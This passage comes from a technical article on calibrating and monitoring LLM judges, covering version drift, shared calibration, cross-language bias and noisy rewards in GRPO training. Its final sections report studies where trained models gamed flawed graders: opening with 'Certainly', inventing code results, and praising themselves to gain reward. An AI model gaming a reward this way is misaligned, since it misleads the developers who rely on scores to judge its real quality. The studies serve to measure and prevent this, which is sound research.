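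Changing the instructions did not remove the difference between the models. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%. No model's rate moved by more than 25 percentage points across Guo's changes to the prompt and the software running the models.

Part of the shift came from what the models wrote about each paper. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and asked both versions of Opus to rate the papers from the written criticism alone. Replacing the old version's criticism with the new version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, the new version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the old version's.

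The order of the papers changed less than the acceptance rate. On another 57 papers, percentile rankings from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version.

Newer judges are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on research proposals, and each changed differently:

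- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Adjusting the average could correct most of this shift.
- **Gemma 3 to 4:** The average barely changed, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Subtracting a single number can't correct both.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between them, so rescaling can't help.

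Updating a judge model sometimes changes little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared how accurately successive releases of the MiniMax model chose the better of two answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. But a general change in strictness may not show up in this kind of test, because it can affect both answers equally.

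In contrast, all five changes of judge version in Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched versions could have mistaken that largest shift for a fall in its students' writing ability. Using human-scored essays to correct both versions' scores reduced the apparent fall to 0.1 points, but the two versions still disagreed about individual essays.

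Editing an AI judge's prompt can change its scores more than replacing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed average scores for summaries by 0.03 to 0.07 on scales from 0 to 1, while giving the original model a stricter prompt lowered them by 0.10 to 0.23.

Little evidence exists yet on how often a judge changes without notice. Most of these measurements compare versions with different names, so they show how large a change can be but not how often a provider alters a model without renaming it. Sunkavalli checked for such changes by having each judge score the same 12 essays at three points in the study, and found that a provider had withdrawn one of the models.

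### Drift in human raters

People's standards can also drift as they grade, as researchers in educational testing have documented in essay raters for decades. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds that a rating may depend on what the rater graded before.

If different raters grade different batches, a difference in their severity can look like a change in the system. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two raters, keeping at least one rater on every batch, and estimating each rater's severity within each batch before reporting a trend. It also recommends treating each version of a judge as a separate rater.

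Mixing in some outputs from earlier batches can reveal a change that double rating misses because all the raters share it, provided that the raters don't recognise the earlier outputs.

### A monitoring routine

A developer can use two sets of human labels to check whether a correction still works. The first set covers *anchor items*, which are fixed outputs that the judge scores repeatedly. Because these outputs never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or its prompt. The second set contains fresh labels on a random sample of current outputs, and shows whether the judge still works on what the system now produces.

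The second set is necessary because an unchanged judge can lose agreement with human standards when users behave differently, policies change or new kinds of cases appear, as *PromptOps* (2026) describes. Anchor items collected before such a change would not reveal the loss of agreement.

A routine based on these studies could work as follows:

1. Record the exact judge version, prompt and settings with every score, and use a fixed version where the provider offers one.
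2. Set aside 100 to 200 anchor items that cover good and bad outputs, and don't use them to fit the regular correction.
3. Score all the anchors with the old and new judge before any planned change, and re-score a few of them continually to catch unplanned ones.
4. Collect fresh labels for every batch, with two raters on some of the outputs.
5. Before refitting, apply the existing correction to the new batch and compare the raw and corrected scores with the fresh labels.
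6. Refit after any change of judge or prompt that shifts the anchor scores, and whenever the fresh labels clearly contradict the existing correction. If the evidence is weak, make only part of the adjustment.
7. Stop using a correction that has made scores worse over several batches.

The comparison in step 5 is an out-of-sample test, because the developer fitted the correction before seeing the new labels.

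Detecting a change in the judge can take fewer labels with anchors than with fresh samples. Suppose an update changes the judge's verdict on 10% of items. With 100 anchors, the standard error of the change in pass rate is about 3 points. Suppose the developer instead compares the judge's bias on two separate samples of 100 labels each. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of items, the standard error of the change in bias is about 6 points.

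Developers need more anchors to detect smaller changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Li ran 60 simulations of the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash on a set of assistant replies. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the switch in four runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five outputs, it detected the switch in all 60, typically after about 100 anchor scores.

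Frequent checks also create false alarms. A standard test with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. Li found that repeating such a test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative is a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money. With each new anchor score, it bets that the judge has become stricter, at odds that would be fair if the judge had not changed. Someone who makes fair bets has at most a 1% chance of turning one unit into 100, however long they play. Li's monitor made ten series of bets on the assistant replies, one for each direction of change on each of five scales, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. The total chance of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%.

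When the anchors show that a new version behaves differently, the right response depends on what has changed. Zhang and Yang propose three checks, in this order:

| Result on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items get nearly the same scores | Don't use the new judge |
| The two versions rank items less consistently than two runs of either version do | Re-score everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
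| More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Refit the correction on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention and had only a few version changes to test them on. Anchors can also understate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of anchors crossed the pass mark, but 33% of the wider set of proposals did. Refitting on the anchors reduced the 33% to 19%.

A developer can sometimes keep old labels when refitting. If each batch has enough fresh labels, the developer can correct that batch's average with PPI without assuming anything about earlier batches. If a batch has only a few fresh labels, adding older ones reduces noise, but only labels for the same judge version and prompt are suitable. The developer can give the older labels less weight when the fresh ones disagree with them, which serves the same purpose as the shorter windows and partial corrections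 in the forecasting studies.

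## Using one model's correction on another model

A developer who tests a new model every month would rather not collect new human labels each time. *Shared calibration* seems to remove that need by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's outputs and using them to correct the scores of later models. Correcting ten models separately at 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels, while shared calibration takes 200.

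Old labels are safer to reuse when only the judge changes because, as Fiedler points out, the new judge can grade the outputs people have already labelled. When the graded model changes, the old labels describe another model's outputs, and the correction works only if the judge treats both models alike.

### Two assumptions that conflict

Treating two models alike could mean either of two things:

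- **Stable error rates:** The judge passes the same share of good outputs, and fails the same share of bad ones, for both models. The Rogan-Gladen estimator relies on this.
- **Stable meaning of a verdict:** An output that the judge passes is equally likely to be good whichever model wrote it, and so is an output that it fails. This is the assumption behind *imputation*, the earlier correction that avoids dividing by J.

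If the two models have different shares of good outputs, the two assumptions can't both hold unless the judge is perfect. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half the outputs in the calibration set are good. The judge passes 60% of the set. About 75% of the outputs it passes are good, compared with 12.5% of those it fails.

Now suppose 80% of a new model's outputs are good and the judge's error rates stay the same. It passes 78% of the new outputs. Of those, 92% are good, and so are 36% of the outputs it fails, so the old shares of 75% and 12.5% are too low. Three corrections based on the old calibration set give three answers:

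| Correction | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PPI, subtracting the old average error | 0.78 − (0.60 − 0.50) | 0.68 |
| Imputation, using the old shares | 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 | 0.61 |

The raw score of 78% is much closer to the truth than the last two estimates. PPI++ with its usual weight also gives 0.61.

We can't tell from the judge's verdicts which assumption is right. If each kind of verdict were instead as likely to be correct as before, a raw score of 78% would imply a true rate of 61%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 19 points too high. This would require the judge's sensitivity to rise to about 0.96 on the new model and its specificity to fall to about 0.50.

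Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates more plausible, because the same judge reads every output under the same instructions, while the share of good outputs depends on which outputs it reads. They simulated this example's judge on new outputs, half of them good, and varied the share of good outputs in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. By the same arithmetic as in the table, the PPI estimate would range from 40% to 60% and the imputation estimate from 32% to 66%.

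*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found the same pattern in real verdicts on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The first answer won about 51% of the scored pairs, while its share of wins in the calibration pairs was varied from 30% to 70%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which resembles imputation because it converts each judge score into an expected human label, was off by up to 14 points. But when the shares matched, the paper's method had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

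Changing the mix of good and bad answers in a calibration set does not change how the judge treats either kind. This experiment therefore supports the Rogan-Gladen estimator when error rates are stable, but it does not test whether they are stable from one model to another.

### When a judge treats two models differently

Fiedler derives the error that shared calibration causes when the rates differ. If θ is the new model's true pass rate and J comes from the old model, the corrected score is wrong by

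[ θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity ] / J

For example, if the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on a new model with 80% good outputs, the error is 0.8 × (−0.1) / 0.6, or about −13 points.

Comparisons are more fragile. When two models share a calibration set, the specificity term cancels out of the difference between their scores:

corrected difference = difference in raw scores / J

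When J is positive, this correction can only enlarge the raw difference between the two models, so if the judge's bias has put the wrong model ahead, shared calibration widens that model's lead.

PPI++ also has this problem. Fiedler proves that with another model's labels, PPI++ is unbiased only if its weight λ is 1/J, even when error rates are stable. That weight turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

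Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true pass rates differed by five points. In one set, Fiedler varied the judge's J for the first model and kept it 0.05 higher for the second. Even when J was moderate, the 95% intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference less than 95% of the time. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap in J, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The intervals from PPI++ with separate labels for each model contained the true difference close to 95% of the time as J varied, and PPI++ was comparatively stable as the gap in J grew.

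These simulations were fairly kind to shared calibration. Sensitivity and specificity always rose together, so their effects on the corrected score partly cancelled.

### A wrong winner in biology

Fiedler also tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the reference labels. The test compared Qwen 2.5 7B, treated as the established model with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B, treated as a new model with none. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

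The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as shared calibration, divided between the two models. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | +14.9 (+6 to +24) |
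| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34 to −12) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−11 to −1) | −0.8 (−9 to +7) | −0.8 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, shared calibration put it 33 points behind, and the whole interval for the difference was below zero. J was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma 3, mostly because the judge's sensitivity differed: Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction counted Gemma 3's extra failures as evidence of wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 24%. Its true accuracy was 77%, and its raw score was 70%. The error formula accounts for about 46 of the 52 points of error.

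Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead. Fiedler also ran PPI++ with twice as many labels, and three of the four biology intervals from that run lay entirely above the true lead.

The likely reason is an unlucky draw of calibration questions. The widths of the published intervals imply that Gemma 3 answered about 81% of those questions correctly and Qwen about 68%, a gap of 13 points compared with 4.8 on the test questions. Because J was so low for Gemma 3, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions to score that model. Both judges used the same questions, so their similar errors are not independent evidence against PPI++.

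In mathematics the models were almost tied, but shared calibration gave Qwen a statistically significant lead with either judge. Both PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference. PPI++ intervals also contained the true difference in law and engineering, the other two subjects Fiedler tested.

The law results show how a raw comparison can be right by luck. Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when only 33% and 31% were. The two large errors nearly cancelled, so Gemma 3's raw lead of 2.5 points was almost right.

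### Checking whether the error rates match

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting shared calibration. J should be high enough for both models, and the difference between their Js should be small, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In biology, the difference was −0.29 for Mistral Large (interval −0.46 to −0.13) and −0.35 for Gemma 4 31B, a clear warning against sharing calibration there.

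In mathematics, the same checks detected no problem, although the comparisons were wrong. The difference in J for Mistral Large was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02. That interval includes zero, but it also includes differences large enough to cause serious errors. Even a small mismatch can make one model falsely appear better when the two are nearly tied.

A judge can also have the same J on two models even when its sensitivity and specificity differ widely between them. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the old model, and the reverse on the new one. J is 0.6 for both, but applying the old model's calibration to the new model would underestimate the new model's pass rate by 33 percentage points, whatever the true rate.

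In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen, a statistically significant difference. Its sensitivity was higher for Gemma 3, however, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. With shared calibration, Gemma 3's estimated lead was 20.8 points, but its true lead was 1.2.

A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. For Mistral Large in mathematics, this would have shown a significant difference in sensitivity. But for Gemma 4 31B, neither rate differed significantly between the models, and the comparison was still wrong.

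The checks also need labels for the new model's outputs, so they use up much of the saving that makes shared calibration attractive. For a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a specificity of about 0.7, labeling 100 good and 100 bad outputs from each model gives an interval of about ±0.15 for the difference in J. Narrowing that to ±0.05 takes about 920 of each kind from each model. A developer with that many labels for the new model could use PPI++ instead and avoid the assumption. The checks are worthwhile mainly when the developer will use the same judge and models in many similar evaluations later.

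### Testing the corrected score directly

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper test that checks the corrected average instead of the error rates behind it. The developer labels a random sample of 50 to 200 outputs from the new model and compares those labels with the corrected scores. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the old correction doesn't fit the new model.

In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and scores from the stronger GPT-5 as reference labels. They fitted the correction on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on four other sets of answers to the same prompts. The correction passed the test on a repeat run of Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a model instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming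 problems, a correction failed, with an error of 0.065, when GPT-4o mini judged its own answers.

The three passes may be weak evidence for models from other developers, since all three involved Llama models. They also relied on reference labels for a quarter of the answers, and a smaller sample would miss more errors. If individual corrected scores typically differ from the labels by 0.4, a sample of 100 gives an interval of about ±8 points, so a pass would rule out only large errors.

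The same labels can also fix the estimate. We take the average of label minus corrected score over the labeled outputs and add it to the new model's average corrected score. This is PPI with the old correction's output in place of the judge's raw verdict. Because the labels are for the new model's outputs, an old correction that no longer fits makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

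### Reweighting old labels

Some methods try to adapt old labels to new outputs by reweighting them. Suppose 20% of the calibration answers contain code, but 60% of the new answers do. Each labelled answer with code would then count three times as much as before, and each one without code half as much. This works if similar answers have similar errors and the calibration set contains answers like the new ones.

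*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this across eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Each of 13 judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction for these probabilities on one task and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations of judges, tasks and answering models.

In the main group of 448 combinations, the average squared error was 0.362 with or without reweighting. A simple classifier could almost always identify which task a question came from, so the old task contained hardly any questions like the new ones. In an artificial test with enough overlap between the tasks' questions, reweighting reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256.

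A correction based on stable error rates did no better. It used the judge's scores on the new task to estimate the new share of correct answers, and it made the probabilities worse in 49% of the combinations. It used only 16 new scores, though, so noise may explain part of the failure.

A few labels from the new task were more useful. The table shows how often two standard corrections made the judge's probabilities worse:

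| Correction | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling, which adjusts two | 34% | 12% |

Much of the contrast between 34% and 9% that Afrin and Shihab emphasise comes from the choice of method. Temperature scaling carried over fairly well even without new labels. The study also used answers from two very small models, with only 40 questions per task.

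The difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks poorly predicted whether a correction would work. Its correlation with the change in error was 0.25 in the main group, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for the second answering model. Afrin and Shihab also designed a formal test to prove that a correction had failed, but with 1,024 labels from the new task, it detected only 13% of the failures.

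Reweighting one model's answers to represent another's is even harder. Landesberg and Narayan used answers that one model had already written to estimate how well it and several other models would perform. Their estimates ranked pairs of models correctly 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When they instead generated new answers and applied the old correction to the judge's scores, they ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

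A correction can also stay about as accurate on new data while its confidence intervals become too narrow. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied a correction fitted on one collection of human votes to two others. The average error in the models' ratings barely increased, but intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only 71% and 82% of the time. Recalculating the width of the intervals with labels from the new collections raised both figures to about 94%.

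### Moving between languages

The prompt's language can change a judge's bias even when the work being graded stays the same. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judges score the same software projects with prompts in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. A correction that matched the two judges in English would therefore widen their gap in Spanish.

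Mahmood and colleagues propose an adjustment that needs no human labels. For each judge and language, they calculate

judge's average in that language − judge's overall average − all judges' average in that language + overall average

and subtract the result from the judge's scores. GPT-4o's Spanish scores, for example, were about 21 points lower than its general strictness and the other judges' Spanish scores would predict, so the adjustment raises them by that amount. On a separate set of 10,500 comparisons in seven languages, it raised agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%.

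The adjustment can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scored Swahili answers five points too low, the formula would give an adjustment of zero. Such shared errors are a realistic concern in languages with little training data. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o's bias towards text that reads like a translation was small in widely used languages and much larger in languages with few resources.

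In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) asked whether a judge would rank six models the same way in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The models wrote customer-support conversations from identical specifications. Rankings for grammar and readability were similar across the languages, but Chung and Freienthal report almost no agreement between some of the coherence rankings. That result is doubtful, because the average coherence scores they publish put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages.

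Their practical advice, which does not depend on that result, is to have experts label about 100 examples in each new language and check the judge's rankings against those labels before relying on it. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) likewise concludes that developers should validate both the judge and its prompt separately for each language.

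## Training a model on a corrected judge

The corrections in earlier sections estimate the quality of existing outputs. Training uses the judge's verdicts to change what the model writes, so a correction that works for scoring may have no effect on training, or may stop working as the model changes.

In a common training method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt and the judge gives each a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training software then *standardises* the rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge passes two answers out of eight, each pass becomes +1.73 and each fail becomes −0.58. Each update makes the model more likely to write answers with positive values and less likely to write those with negative values.

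Correcting the average reward by shifting every reward equally therefore doesn't change what the model learns. If PPI shows that the average reward is 0.1 too high, subtracting 0.1 from every reward also lowers the group's average by 0.1, so the standardised values stay the same. To change what the model learns to prefer, a correction must change how the rewards for answers to the same prompt compare.

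### Correcting each reward

With known error rates, a developer can correct each reward instead of the average. Let f be the false-pass rate (one minus specificity), and let a pass earn a and a fail earn b. The developer wants good answers to earn 1 on average and bad answers to earn 0:

sensitivity × a + (1 − sensitivity) × b = 1

f × a + (1 − f) × b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J × (a − b) = 1, so a pass must earn 1/J more than a fail. Putting that into the second equation gives b = −f/J and a = (1 − f)/J. One formula covers both:

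corrected reward = (verdict − f) / J

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the reward is 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for a pass and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for a fail. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a good answer and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for a bad one. Individual rewards are still often wrong, but they are unbiased, and their average over many answers is the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

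The method comes from work by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on training classifiers with mislabelled examples. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives their formula, which combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label and divides the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Replacing the loss with a reward of 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad" produces the formula above.

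### Why standardising cancels the correction

The corrected reward is the raw reward divided by J, minus a constant. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 1/J. If the example judge passes two of four answers, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected reward | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| Raw reward, standardised | +1 | −1 |
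| Corrected reward, standardised | +1 | −1 |

The correction matters here only if J is negative, because dividing by J then swaps the signs and reverses the judge.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) points out this cancellation and proposes two ways to avoid it. One uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

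With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every reward difference by 1/J. The model still learns to prefer the same answers, but the rewards count for more relative to the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Correcting a judge with a J of 0.6 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 0.6 and the learning rate by 1.67.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with *reward models*, which are models trained to score answers. They converted the scores to passes and fails and estimated the error rates from labelled answers. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (APPS) with Dr. GRPO:

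| Task and trained model | Reward model | False passes | False fails | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
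| Programming, Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

All six results improved, but some of the improvement may be due to chance. Applying the correction before standardising should have made no difference in a test with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Since two equivalent methods differed by almost four points, a two-point gain from one run is weak evidence that the correction helps.

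Simulations with known error rates raise a similar doubt. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, but the model reached only 65.7% with perfect rewards. Corrected rewards can't contain more information than perfect ones, so part of the gain must have another cause, such as the weaker penalty.

The calibration set was also somewhat artificial. El Mansouri and colleagues made its wrong answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to correct ones, and these errors may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than the trained model's own mistakes.

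### Random errors mainly slow learning

If a judge's errors are equally likely on all good answers and on all bad ones, the model has no way to earn more reward by producing them. As long as J is positive, good answers earn more on average and become more common. *Rate or Fate?* derives how quickly this happens under GRPO. If p is the share of bad answers and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, p falls at a rate proportional to

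(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

With the example judge, a model learns at 61% of the speed it would with a perfect judge when half the answers are good, and at 19% when 99% are good. In the second case, about 93% of the answers that the judge fails are good, so training mostly penalizes answers it should reward.

This theory predicts that training on an imperfect judge eventually reaches the same accuracy as training on a perfect one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that came close. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 5% to 76% with correct rewards, and to 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed.

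Other experiments found larger losses. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated wrong labels on up to 70% of mathematics and science questions, but got worse when 50% of the labels on graph problems were wrong. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that using more computation to generate many more answers per prompt did not close the accuracy gap caused by a noisy reward.

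The penalty for moving away from the starting model explains some of these losses. Errors weaken the rewards but not the penalty, so the two balance before the model has improved as much as it would with accurate rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. Dividing the rewards by J, without standardising them afterwards, can restore their original strength relative to the penalty.

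How errors are spread across prompts also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that moderate errors mostly affected the speed of learning. But Gupta and Joshi report that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by three to five. This is probably because scattered errors affect more groups. With eight answers per group, reversing 10% of individual rewards would affect 57% of groups.

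### Errors that the model can exploit

Errors tied to a feature of the answer can redirect learning, because the model can change the feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect automatic checker. The table gives the share of sums each model answered correctly after training:

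| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85% | 93% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69% | 54% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

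False fails did little lasting harm when the model could avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker failed every correct answer written in English. Almost no answers earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then to do the sums.

False passes were more harmful. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the models learned to begin with that word and then work through the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the reward did little to improve the models further. When "python" triggered them, the models learned to write computer code and invent its result, so the reward made wrong answers more common.

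Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded feature appears at the start of training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than others. Features associated with worse answers led to collapse if they were common and usually disappeared if they were rare. Features associated with better answers spread and stopped progress early.

The error rates before training did not predict these outcomes. A checker that passed wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low, made fewer false passes at first than one that allowed both, but it led to worse results. When the checker passed approximate answers, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates of training. This brought its J close to zero, so a correction based on the original J would have been badly wrong.

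Known error rates are also not enough when mistakes depend on the question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested two corrections by Cai and colleagues that assume errors are random. Some answer keys contained a wrong answer that the model tended to give. The corrections brought no significant improvement, and Gupta and Joshi note that one of them failed even with the true error rates. The model's usual mistake on the affected questions earned a reward every time, and there was no way to tell from an average error rate which questions those were.

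A model doesn't always exploit false passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests missed some bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests wrongly raised the training reward by about eight points but barely affected accuracy on new problems. False passes' share of rewards did not grow during training. However, nearly half of the rewards for false passes went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks with weak tests.

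### Why the highest scores contain the most bias

Selecting answers by score can favour those the judge overrates, even if the judge's average bias is zero. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent bias, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because quality and bias have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average. Answers scoring 2 therefore have an expected quality and an expected bias of 1 each.

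A developer who checks a random sample of all answers would find an average bias of zero and subtract nothing. The answers scoring 2 would still be one point worse than they looked, and those are the answers that training makes more common. The bias grows as selection becomes stronger:

| Answers to choose from | Expected top score | Its expected quality | Its expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
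| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

A developer with enough labels could discover that quality is on average half the score, and halve every score. This would make the estimates accurate but not change which answer has the highest score. To choose better answers, the developer needs information about the bias in each answer's score, such as whether the answer has a feature that raises its score without improving its quality.

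In this example, stronger selection still improves quality. Training can do worse than selection because it also creates new answers. If the model can add bias more easily than quality, or if adding bias lowers quality, the score can rise while quality falls.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a score as quality plus bias plus noise. They gave a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward when an answer contained a feature such as certain words, a set format or praise for itself. They then trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, with four biases on each.

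The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between updates 68 and 478. It did so sooner when answers with the feature the judge favoured already tended to be good. On instruction-following tasks, it began to use the favoured words at about update 116 and to praise itself at about update 478. It never exploited the bias in the other two runs, perhaps because the feature was too rare.

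The bonus for self-praise also lowered real performance. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with it.

### Correcting a reward model after training it

A developer who knows which feature causes the bias can subtract its effect from each reward. Unlike a correction based on error rates, this subtraction can change which of two answers to a prompt gets the higher reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length this way without retraining the reward model. It estimates the effect of length from the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts that average.

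Suppose a 500-word answer scores 7 and answers of about that length average 6.5. A 200-word answer scores 6, and answers of about that length average 5. Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 1, so the shorter answer now scores higher. As with regression on length, this can remove deserved credit.

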